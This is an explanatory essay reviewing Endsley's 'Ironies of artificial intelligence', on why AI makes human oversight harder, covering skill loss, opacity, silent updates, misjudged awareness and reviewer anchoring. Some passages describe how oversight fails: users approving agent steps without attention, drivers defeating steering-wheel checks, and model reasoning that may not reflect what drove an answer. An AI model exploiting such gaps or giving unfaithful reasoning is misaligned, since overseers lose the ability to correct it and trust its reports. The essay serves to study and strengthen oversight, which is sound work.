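# Endsley's "Ironies of artificial intelligence": why AI makes human oversight harder

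## The paper and the ideas it builds on

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* is a review article by Mica Endsley, an engineer in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. It appeared in 2023 in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a special issue of *Ergonomics*. The article is about human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated or AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Endsley argues that AI makes this job harder, and that in several respects the difficulty grows as the AI improves. The title echoes a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge from forty years earlier, and Endsley begins by asking how Bainbridge's warnings have held up. The article reports no new experiment or data and draws on older research, much of it on aircraft and some of it Endsley's own.

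The five ironies are these:

1. AI is still not very intelligent, so people will have to go on working alongside it and making up for its limits.
2. As an AI system becomes more intelligent and adaptive, people become less able to understand it.
3. As it becomes more capable, people get worse at adjusting their own behavior to cover its shortcomings.
4. As it becomes more intelligent it also becomes more obscure, and people find it harder to identify its limits and biases and to decide when to use it.
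5. As it communicates more naturally, people find it harder to tell how far to trust it.

Summaries often reduce the article to three properties of AI: brittleness (a tendency to fail abruptly in situations unlike the training data), opacity (nobody, including the developers, can readily inspect the reasons for an output) and ongoing learning. Brittleness is most of what Endsley means by AI not being very intelligent (irony 1). Opacity is why people cannot understand the system (irony 2) or find its biases (irony 4). Ongoing learning is also part of irony 2, because what users have learned about a system goes out of date as it changes. The main omissions are Endsley's points about how badly people judge their own awareness (irony 3) and how fluent language affects their trust (irony 5).

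### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Bainbridge thought that human operators' contribution to an industrial plant might become more crucial as its control system became more advanced, whereas automation was expected to make operators matter less.

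The argument starts with the designer, who may see operators as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary mix with little support for any of them. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and, if it isn't working, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, since people easily recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of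 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. The plant has automatic control because the computer does the job better than the operator. If it decides faster, using more variables and more exact criteria, even a fully attentive operator cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Of all the points in the 1983 paper, this one seems to apply most directly to AI.

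When operators have to take over, something has already gone wrong. They must take unusual actions while out of practice and without a fresh sense of the state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

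Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, illustrated this argument with accidents. In one, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco in 1985 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft fell into a steep spiral dive, and the crew regained control only after the forces of the dive had pulled the landing gear out of its housing, which slowed the aircraft. Because Strauch picked accidents that fit Bainbridge's account, they serve only as examples and cannot test it.

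### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Endsley's earlier work on situation awareness describes what that crew lacked. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report, uses Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For the 747 crew, perception meant noticing the dead engine and the autopilot's growing correction. Comprehension meant realizing that the correction was hiding how close the aircraft was to losing control. Projection meant foreseeing that the autopilot would reach the limit of what it could correct and release control. A pilot who achieved only perception could still be surprised by the dive.

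A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. For instance, a pilot might know that a particular autopilot compensates for uneven thrust up to a limit and then disconnects. A mental model is fairly stable, while situation awareness changes from minute to minute. Situation awareness depends on the mental model because pilots use the model to decide where to look and to interpret readings.

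Someone who monitors a system instead of doing the task is out of the loop. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) describes two resulting delays. People are slow to detect that something is wrong, and then slow to work out what the system is doing and take over by hand. Endsley attributes these delays to three kinds of cause: lapses in vigilance or too much trust in the system, less or different feedback than the operator had before, and taking in information passively instead of working with it to do the task.

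Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied these causes experimentally. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, an early form of AI, and compared different levels of operator control, including what happened when the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control operators kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost, and Endsley and Kiris judged that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the loss. They inferred this explanation from the pattern of results, and the experiment bears much more on awareness than on fading skill. In one respect it is a better guide to AI than the aviation evidence, because the machine advised on a decision rather than just holding a course.

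Endsley drew on several decades of such research to describe the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and "able to take over manual control when needed". For Endsley, adding automation can mean automating more functions, using automation for longer, using higher levels of it, or letting it run through longer sequences of tasks. The level describes how work is divided between the person and the computer. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces a ten-step scale by Kaber and Endsley, from manual control to full automation, based on whether the person or the computer monitors, generates options, selects among them and carries out the choice.

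The conundrum is about how well overseers perform, so it doesn't establish whether safety improves overall. A system that fails a tenth as often as its predecessor may well do less harm in total, even if its overseer handles each failure worse. Christopher Wickens's lumberjack effect, which Endsley cites as related work, describes this trade-off: automation improves performance in routine conditions but worsens it when the automation fails.

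### What the accidents can show

For evidence outside the laboratory, Endsley relies largely on accident reviews. Endsley cites 26 accidents at major airlines from 1972 to 2013, all related to automation that, by Endsley's account, the pilots struggled to understand. The count comes from Gawron (2019), *Automation in Aviation*, a report for the research organization MITRE.

Gawron's list is looser than that description suggests. Gawron presents its 26 entries as examples of "incidents and accidents" and labels only ten as fatal crashes. In several of the others, the crew recovered. One entry is a flight by Airbus itself that involved a simulated engine failure. Another is a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago that US investigators attributed to the pilot's late use of reverse thrust, which is hard to read as confusion about automation. All but two entries date from 1996 or earlier, probably because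 many came from a 1996 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration, so the list cannot show whether the problem has grown or shrunk.

Individual entries are still instructive, and two of them support a good argument about the design of the control for setting an A320's descent. In June 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set a descent rate of 3,000 feet per minute instead of the intended descent angle of 3.0 degrees. Somebody caught the error, but only after the aircraft had dropped below its minimum altitude. In January 1992 the crew of another A320, near Strasbourg, apparently made the same kind of error, setting 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

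No such list can show that automation made flying more dangerous or made pilots less able to step in. That would require knowing how many flights used the same automation without trouble, how often it prevented an accident, and how crews without it coped with comparable emergencies. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* went a little further, using US accident records from 1983 to 1999. In a regression, the contribution of automation problems to total accidents was not statistically significant, while that of mechanical problems was (p = 0.042). The analysis appears to use one data point per year, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The result therefore does little to weaken Endsley's case, though it doesn't support it either.

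In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from a confidential reporting system for US aviation. The most common failure of situation awareness was a failure to monitor. The most common reason for that was distraction by another task, which also happens to pilots without automation. Over-reliance on automation was a separate category.

Endsley also cites the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada and the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout as signs that out-of-the-loop failures also happen outside aviation. The same limits apply to this evidence. The accidents show that the failure Bainbridge described happens, sometimes with serious harm, but the claim that automation causes it has to rest on experiments.

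### Does skill loss carry over to AI?

Endsley holds that Bainbridge's original ironies "equally apply" to AI. The reasoning is that people lose skills and awareness and face a heavier mental workload because their role changes from doing the task to overseeing it, whether the machine's behavior comes from hand-written rules or machine learning. This is plausible, but it is an argument by analogy, and Endsley concedes that relatively little research had examined how AI affects people's skills.

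The best-known test since then is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. From then on, the detector was active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the detector was introduced (795 patients) with those done without AI in the three months after (648 patients), excluding each center's first 100 procedures after the change. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed all of them. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

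The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after exposure to AI.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who went through the same months without AI, so other changes between autumn and winter could account for some of the fall. The reason for the examination was also unknown for more than a third of the patients. The rate of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most, was almost unchanged (0.062 per examination before, 0.063 after).

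It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or only changed how they searched. The researchers' dataset includes 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 per doctor. Screening work probably added to that, but it is still little exposure compared with an average of more than 27 years' experience. Bainbridge was describing abilities that fade through long disuse, whereas a habit of waiting for the machine's marker could form much faster and might disappear as fast. In a letter responding to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which AI assistance reduced how far endoscopists' eyes traveled over the bowel wall. That fits a change in how the doctors searched, though the experiment measured behavior with the AI switched on.

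van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, proposed a milder interpretation, "skill reallocation": doctors practice less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. On their account this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The steady figure for advanced adenomas is compatible with this, but the study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now determine whether the effect is genuine. So the Polish result is some evidence for Endsley's claim that the old irony carries over, and it is a good deal weaker than its headline number.

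The proposed remedies for this effect, if it is real, have changed little since 1983. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them simulator practice, though she warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Endsley asks for training in both the underlying manual skills and the handling of the AI, with refreshers as the system changes. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In medicine, practising without AI on real patients may deprive them of its benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, a gain that a patient examined on an AI-off day would forgo. They point out in their reply that this gain may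 be overstated if the doctors in the trials' control groups had already lost some of their skill through using AI.

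## Why people struggle to understand an AI system and its limits

Fading skill is a problem with both AI and older automation. The ironies Endsley adds arise from the AI system itself, which still fails sometimes, and in ways its overseers cannot easily understand or foresee.

### The failures that remain

Irony 1 is that AI is still not very intelligent. AI systems are brittle, meaning they can fail in situations unlike their training data, and real work keeps producing such situations. The other ironies depend on this one, since nobody would need to oversee a system that never failed.

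The limits that Endsley described in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* are those of systems in early 2023. AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, had mastered a tightly constrained problem without the unusual cases that occur in real settings. Systems that relied on cameras and other sensors were often inaccurate and handled noisy data poorly. Following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, Endsley also argued that machine learning has no model of cause and effect, which it would need to predict events, simulate possible actions or generalize to new situations. ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it held and predict the next words, which made it "an excellent mimic". In a later interview, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley still held that AI only recognizes statistical patterns and acts on them.

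The claim that AI systems only recombine what people gave them is out of date, because in 2026 they settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. One was a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, which an OpenAI model disproved in May.

Irony 1 still holds without so strong a claim. It requires only that AI systems still make some mistakes that matter, and that a person is in a position to catch them. The first condition is easy to support. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared versions of commercial language models on the routine job of judging how relevant a document is to a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the items that the older version had judged correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level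 LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of a small Qwen model that named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale. These are light models, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest ones fail.

As AI moves on to harder work, more of its remaining mistakes may be ones the available overseer could not catch even with full attention. Very few people can find a gap in a new proof, for example, though almost anyone can look up which animal is the loudest.

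### Opacity and wrong mental models

Endsley's second irony is that people understand a system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Endsley attributes this to the system's opacity and to the way it changes. Engineers write the rules of traditional automation, so users can in principle learn them. A machine-learning system has no such readable rules, so users have to form a mental model of it from experience, and that mental model is often wrong.

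Endsley's discussion of opacity relies on *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* by Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in a program on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. They trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari maze game. It usually finished all or most of the first level, and it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly by turning into a side street at the last moment, but their software could not produce a sensible explanation of its moves. They suspected that the agent was at fault, so they made small changes to the game, such as removing enemies or marking some patches of the board as already visited, and its score collapsed. The agent had memorized good moves for familiar situations, so there was no further reasoning behind them to explain. More varied training helped. In another game, the better of two algorithms coped with 90%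 of new variants after training on 10,000 others.

Druce and colleagues then studied users with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II. The users defended a base with two groups of soldiers, and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers had built hidden faults into the AI so that it did badly in about a third of the rounds. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers, the AI stopped attacking and just walked toward the enemy.

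Participants formed what the researchers call "impressively wrong" mental models. Some saw a few failures, decided the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others explained its behavior as they would a person's, saying it was scared of the big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but still rejected it, because no human would fail that way. The researchers describe these as themes and give no counts. The faults were also deliberately arbitrary, so they must have been harder to guess than many natural ones.

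Endsley reports that such mental models resist correction, but leaves out the study's main result. Participants' mental models and scores improved after they worked through the explanations, whereas Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Many participants learned to lure enemies out of the quadrant that triggered a fault. The study is therefore better evidence that people misunderstand AI without explanations than that they cannot learn to understand it.

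It also doesn't show that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent. Showing that would require comparing how well people predict more and less capable systems. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI might make a better teammate than a more capable one, but they did not test this.

### Explanations and live displays

Endsley offers explainability as a remedy for this irony. Explainability features show people what a system can and cannot do, and which factors it takes into account. She notes that existing methods have often helped developers more than end users. For instance, a heatmap marks the parts of an image that influenced a decision, but users must still work out from many such maps how the system would behave in other situations. Explanations can also mislead. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), they may highlight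 variables that have no statistical relationship with the outcome the system is predicting.

Time also limits how well people can use explanations. Participants in the StarCraft study replayed finished games, followed a tutorial led by an experimenter and read explanations aloud. The researchers had ruled out explanations during play because the AI was too complex. Pilots and drivers can't stop to study explanations, and Endsley warns that explaining every action could easily overload people who must decide in real time.

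For those settings she prefers transparency, by which she means a live display of the system's present state. It has three parts, which a partly automated car can illustrate:

- Awareness of the task: the display shows which vehicles and lane markings the car has detected, and what it expects them to do.
- Awareness of the AI: it shows how well the system is coping, and that roadworks ahead may be beyond it.
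- Awareness of the teamwork: it shows whether the driver or the car is steering, and when that will change.

Another advantage of a live display is that it reflects changes in the system that the user hasn't kept up with. But Endsley's full list of what it should show also includes the system's goals, its projected actions, the reliability of its information and its confidence in its assessments, which could overload people too. The hardest item to display is the system's ability to handle the present situation and the next one. A brittle system may not detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and Endsley says researchers have yet to develop systems that can reliably do so. The display would then be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the driver needs it most.

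Endsley writes that "two extensive meta-analyses" showed significant benefits of transparency for out-of-the-loop problems, situation awareness and trust. In her reference list, however, the two sources are a systematic literature review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) and the fifth edition of a textbook, *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, by Wickens and colleagues (2022). A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate the size of an effect, while a systematic review gathers studies by stated rules and need not pool their results. The review can still be good evidence, and the textbook may discuss a pooled analysis, but Endsley gives no effect size and does not say how many of the studies involved machine learning. Greater trust is also a benefit only when the system is trustworthy.

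*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), says more cautiously that transparency, explainability and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites for effective oversight". That seems about right. The StarCraft study supports explanations that people study afterwards, but it does not show that a live display works under pressure.

### When the system changes

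Few deployed systems seem to fit Endsley's description of machine learning as constantly improving as it meets new situations. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes three ways developers may update a model: occasionally, when someone notices a problem; in separate steps, while monitoring it all the time; or continuously, by feeding new data back into it. Only continuous updating matches Endsley's description. Large commercial language models are mostly released as versions, and all nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined in *Silent Updates* offer dated or otherwise versioned models. A version that stays fixed for some months gives users time to learn how it behaves.

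The objection is sound, but replacing one version with another can cause the same trouble. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, recommended an answer for each. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer computed for them, for no gain or loss. Accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so players could make money only by learning when Marvin erred, for example on blue squares.

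After the 75th object, the researchers replaced Marvin with a more accurate version that was right 85% of the time. For some players the new version made no new kinds of error, and their results improved. For others it failed on objects that the old version had handled correctly. At least until they adjusted, these players did worse than they would have done with no update, because they had to learn the new pattern from their own mistakes.

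Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it introduces no new errors, and they measure compatibility as a fraction:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

They trained simple classifiers on 200 examples, and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The new classifiers were more accurate, but C ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Ordinary training optimizes overall accuracy, regardless of which cases the old version got right. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for errors on those cases. Developers can adjust its weight, and up to a point compatibility improved with little loss of accuracy.

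Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, and newer comparisons seem to show smaller regressions. The 5.7% regression in the Gemini comparison corresponds to a C of about 0.94. The loss was larger among the small open models that Sheng and Lu compared on one set of programming problems. The older model in each pair had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems, and the newer one failed on 10 to 17 of those. Neither study involved users. A few new errors may do less damage than Bansal's updates did, but they may be harder to find because users would rarely encounter them.

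People can struggle to tell whether an update has made an AI system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this with 280 people, who corrected an agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round, the researchers replaced the agent with another and told participants that the new one might be better or worse. One group watched the old and new agents side by side on the board where they had just corrected the old one. When the new agent was worse across boards in general, this group made the right choice 42.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Another group watched the two agents on a board where their scores differed most, and made the right choice 72.7% of the time.

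The second display is a promising form of explanation because it explains the change instead of the system. But the researchers needed a way to score both agents to choose the board, and anyone who can do that could simply tell users which agent scored better. The display would be more useful for showing people where an update has made the system worse. Participants were about equally satisfied with both displays, so asking users whether an explanation helped them is a poor test of it. The participants were not experts, and the task was a toy problem.

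People may also be slow to relearn a system that has changed. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for learning from evidence) prescribes. If the same holds after an update, users will keep treating the new version like the old one for some time.

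All this assumes that users know an update has happened. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of the nine providers publish release notes, but that these cover new models and prices much better than changes in the behavior of existing models. Only two flagged changes that bear on safety. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while changing the model behind it across ten releases, though it did document the changes. Providers can also alter the instructions, filters and routing around a model without changing the model itself. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an AI agent's memory of past interactions may also change its behavior, sometimes without its users' awareness. Their argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment, but such memory does bring back something like the continuous change that Endsley described.

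Endsley recommends testing people and AI together before a safety-critical system goes into use, to see whether people can understand the system and can detect and overcome its problems in realistic conditions. Developers should measure users' situation awareness and trust as well as the usual usability, and repeat the tests with users before deploying each change. A higher accuracy score would not be enough on its own to approve an update, which is the lesson of Bansal's game.

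Repeating user studies as often as models are now released would be expensive. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a cheaper safeguard for organizations that build on someone else's model. Automatic checks block any update that falls below set standards until somebody has reviewed it. These checks don't involve users, but they could show which updates introduce enough new errors to justify a user study. An organization that wants time for this can stay on a fixed version if the provider offers one, and five of the nine providers document how. No test set will contain every new error, and Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably flags the remaining errors once the model is in use. The best signal depended on the task and on the pair of versions.

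### Limits that nobody has mapped

Irony 4 is partly about bias, which Endsley uses in a wide sense. It covers racial or gender bias in hiring and face recognition, but also any use of a system outside the conditions of its training. Even the developers of an opaque system may not know where the boundary of those conditions lies, and its users, who are usually different people, know less still. Endsley concludes that they cannot tell when to use the system or when to correct it. (The other half of this irony is that the AI's advice sways people's own judgment.)

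A system's limits can also change while the system stays the same. Hatherley gives the example of a diagnostic model in a hospital whose neighborhood grows wealthier, so that patients arrive with different diseases from those in the training data. New record-keeping software could have a similar effect by changing the format of the data. Even a doctor who had learned the model's limits exactly would then be wrong about them, although the model had not been updated. Updating the model to fit the new patients would bring back the problems described in the previous section. The same symptoms might lead to a different diagnosis, and the doctor could not assume that the newer one was right.

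This argument explains why limits are hidden, but not why they should be harder to see in a more intelligent system. Endsley comes closer to a reason in the interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority. She contrasts an image generator that nearly always draws doctors as men, a bias anyone can spot, with a more highly trained system, whose biases are harder to recognize. Rarity alone would have this effect. If a system fails in one case out of ten, a user sees about five failures in 50 cases and may notice what they have in common. If it fails in one case out of a thousand, the user needs about 5,000 cases to see that many. On this reading, the remaining failures are hard to understand because they are rare, which is a milder complaint than the wording of Irony 4 suggests. The pattern of errors also matters, not just the system's capability. Bansal and colleagues found that people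 learn an AI's errors more easily when the errors occur consistently and a simple rule describes them.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to count against Irony 4, since they are more capable than the chatbots of early 2023 and give an overseer more to inspect. How much this helps depends on whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what led to the answer. The model generates the reasoning in much the same way as the answer, so a plausible rationale may not be faithful. Lou and colleagues similarly note that AI agents' fluent explanations can be coherent and still have little basis in evidence. An overseer can still find false facts or missing steps in written reasoning, but cannot treat the absence of visible errors as proof that nothing else influenced the answer. These systems therefore remain opaque in Endsley's sense, though "more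 intelligent, more obscure" is too simple a description of them.

To address hidden limits, Endsley recommends that developers identify a system's biases and the limits of its training, document them for users, and eventually build systems that can recognize those limits themselves. The first step is difficult because, as she also argues, developers may not know the biases. However, they usually know something about the training conditions, such as which hospitals and patients the data came from. A doctor could compare that information with the patient being treated without understanding how the model works.

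Even good documentation helps only if it describes the system people are using. Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they access is the one the provider evaluated.

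## Why people misjudge their own awareness and how far to trust AI

Even an overseer who knew all of an AI system's limits would have to notice when the system was reaching one. Endsley argues that people are bad at this because they misjudge how well they are following events, and because the AI's advice influences the judgment they would use to check it.

### Losing track without noticing

Irony 3 is that people get worse at covering for an AI system's shortcomings as the system becomes more capable. People usually adjust quite well. They watch an unreliable system more closely when they expect it to struggle, and they act cautiously and look for more information when they sense that they are losing track of a situation. But in Endsley's account, AI lowers people's situation awareness more than it lowers their feeling of awareness. A driver who has missed a merging truck doesn't feel that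 anything is missing, and so has no reason to slow down or look around.

Endsley supports this with her 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, which compared objective measures of people's situation awareness with their own ratings of it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she reports that the correlation was very poor. One reason she gives is that people get little feedback on their awareness. Another is that they cannot know what information they have missed.

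A poor correlation between how aware people feel and how aware they are means that the feeling is unreliable, but it could also arise if many people worried needlessly. Irony 3 holds only if people err mainly toward overconfidence, and do so more as AI improves. Endsley supports the second condition with reasoning instead of data. More capable AI works in more situations, so people's awareness should fall further, and the AI's opacity should make that drop harder to notice. She says only that "it can be argued" that the problem is worse with AI.

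People sometimes notice their loss of awareness. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, review studies of programmers who used AI to write code. Some said they understood the code less well than if they had written it themselves, and that they struggled to find its bugs. People may judge their own awareness more accurately when they have to work with the AI's output straight away than when they only have to watch.

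Endsley's main example is a study of Tesla drivers. She reports that 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% over-reliance, and 15% mind-wandering and fatigued driving. The figures come from *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). For that study, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, with interviews averaging 78 minutes. Most drivers had both Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways, and FSD Beta, an unfinished system that also drove on other roads. The researchers recruited drivers through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men. Tesla had chosen who received FSD Beta, starting with people such as owners' club presidents and then adding drivers with high safety scores.

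These percentages are less like survey results than they look, because the first author sorted the drivers' remarks into topics and counted how many drivers had raised each one. Of the 103 drivers, 47 mentioned better awareness with Autopilot and 46 mentioned complacency. The 56 who didn't mention better awareness did not necessarily disagree that theirs had improved. Endsley describes the drivers' belief in better awareness as "at direct odds" with the problems they reported, but 47 and 46 add up to only 93, so it is possible that no driver mentioned both better awareness and complacency.

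De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, cite the same interviews for nearly the opposite conclusion. They list greater attentiveness and less fatigue among Autopilot's benefits, and present these as contrary to what the human-factors literature usually reports. They take the drivers to be right about their own awareness. Endsley thinks the drivers may be right some of the time. She suggests that awareness becomes more variable, because drivers who no longer have to steer can look around more but can also stop paying attention, and that people cannot tell when their awareness is low.

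Interviews cannot settle this dispute, because drivers who say they are more aware are giving the kind of self-rating that Endsley's meta-analysis calls into question. One driver spent much of the time on Autopilot counting other drivers who were using their phones, which does not necessarily mean the driver was aware of what they would need to know to take over. Admissions of inattention, such as one driver's report of going 44 miles without looking up, deserve more weight, because people know whether they had a laptop open and have little reason to invent it.

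Nordhoff and colleagues' view is closer to Endsley's. They warn that such behavior may reduce drivers' awareness even when drivers report being more aware, and they ask for objective measurements on real roads. The measurements they cite are mixed, and one road study found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partly automated driving. De Winter and Eisma's reading seems weaker than Endsley's because it assumes the drivers' self-ratings are accurate, but the interviews don't establish Endsley's reading either.

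Another comparison in the interviews bears more directly on Irony 3. Drivers watched FSD Beta much more closely than Autopilot, often with a tight grip on the wheel and a foot ready over a pedal. One put their attention at 200% of normal with FSD Beta and 80% with Autopilot. FSD Beta was more capable in the sense that it could drive on more kinds of road, but its frequent mistakes kept drivers alert. They relaxed with Autopilot after a long run without trouble. This suggests that reliability, more than capability, leads people to stop compensating for a system's shortcomings. However, drivers may also have been more alert with FSD Beta because city streets demand more attention than highways, and because Tesla had warned them that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

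The clearest evidence that AI can raise confidence while performance falls comes from a different kind of task. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI model got wrong almost every time. One experiment also measured confidence, with these results when no money was at stake:

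| | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |

When participants could win or lose ten cents per answer, they asked the AI for advice a little less often and answered 17% of questions correctly when it was available, but their confidence barely changed (73.5).

It is reasonable to feel more confident after consulting an AI that is usually right. Stronger models often answered most of these questions correctly, so a better AI might have raised accuracy along with confidence. Still, the participants with AI were wrong more often and hardly ever withheld an answer, as Irony 3 predicts. Applying the result to someone who monitors a car or an industrial plant requires a further inference, because these participants were answering a quiz.

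### Keeping people engaged, and handing back control

Endsley's remedy for Irony 3 is meaningful control, which requires people to be able to stay aware of what the system is doing and correct it in time. She recommends dividing the work so that people keep real tasks, which should hold their attention and preserve their expertise. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment gives this some support, since how much control operators kept had a large effect on how much awareness they lost.

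Token tasks meant to keep people attentive are unlikely to work. Tesla checked for drivers' hands by measuring force on the steering wheel, and some of the drivers in the interviews defeated the check by attaching weights to the wheel. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. An agent may repeatedly ask its user to approve the next step, and after a while the user stops paying close attention. Genuine engagement is also demanding. Drivers found FSD Beta stressful, and one reported switching it off 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Many people would rather drive themselves than supervise the car.

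Endsley also wants AI systems to detect when they can't handle a situation, request help, and hand over control in a way that gives people time to rebuild their awareness. According to de Winter and Eisma, hundreds of simulator studies have examined cars that alert the driver to take over, typically with five to seven seconds to avoid an accident. But a car can give that warning only if it detects the problem. Otherwise the driver has to notice the problem alone and may have about a second to act. De Winter and Eisma write that researchers have hardly studied these "silent" takeovers, so most of the testing covers the easier case, where the driver gets a warning.

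### Advice that shapes the check

Irony 4 is partly about how AI advice can bias the person who is supposed to check it. In Endsley's account, the reviewer first anchors on the AI's recommendation, relying too heavily on it because it is the first suggestion they receive. Confirmation bias then leads them to favor information that supports the recommendation as they gather evidence. The AI's bias can add to the reviewer's own, and the format and framing of the recommendation affect how much.

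This matters because people often count a human check as a second, independent safeguard. The share of cases in which an error gets through is:

P(error gets through) = P(AI is wrong) × P(reviewer accepts the answer, given that it is wrong)

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer working alone would make the same mistake in 20% of those. Errors would then get through in 2% of all cases. If seeing the AI's answer first leads the reviewer to accept 60% of the wrong ones, errors would get through in 6% of all cases. An organization that tests its reviewers without the AI would expect a rate of 2% when the actual rate is 6%.

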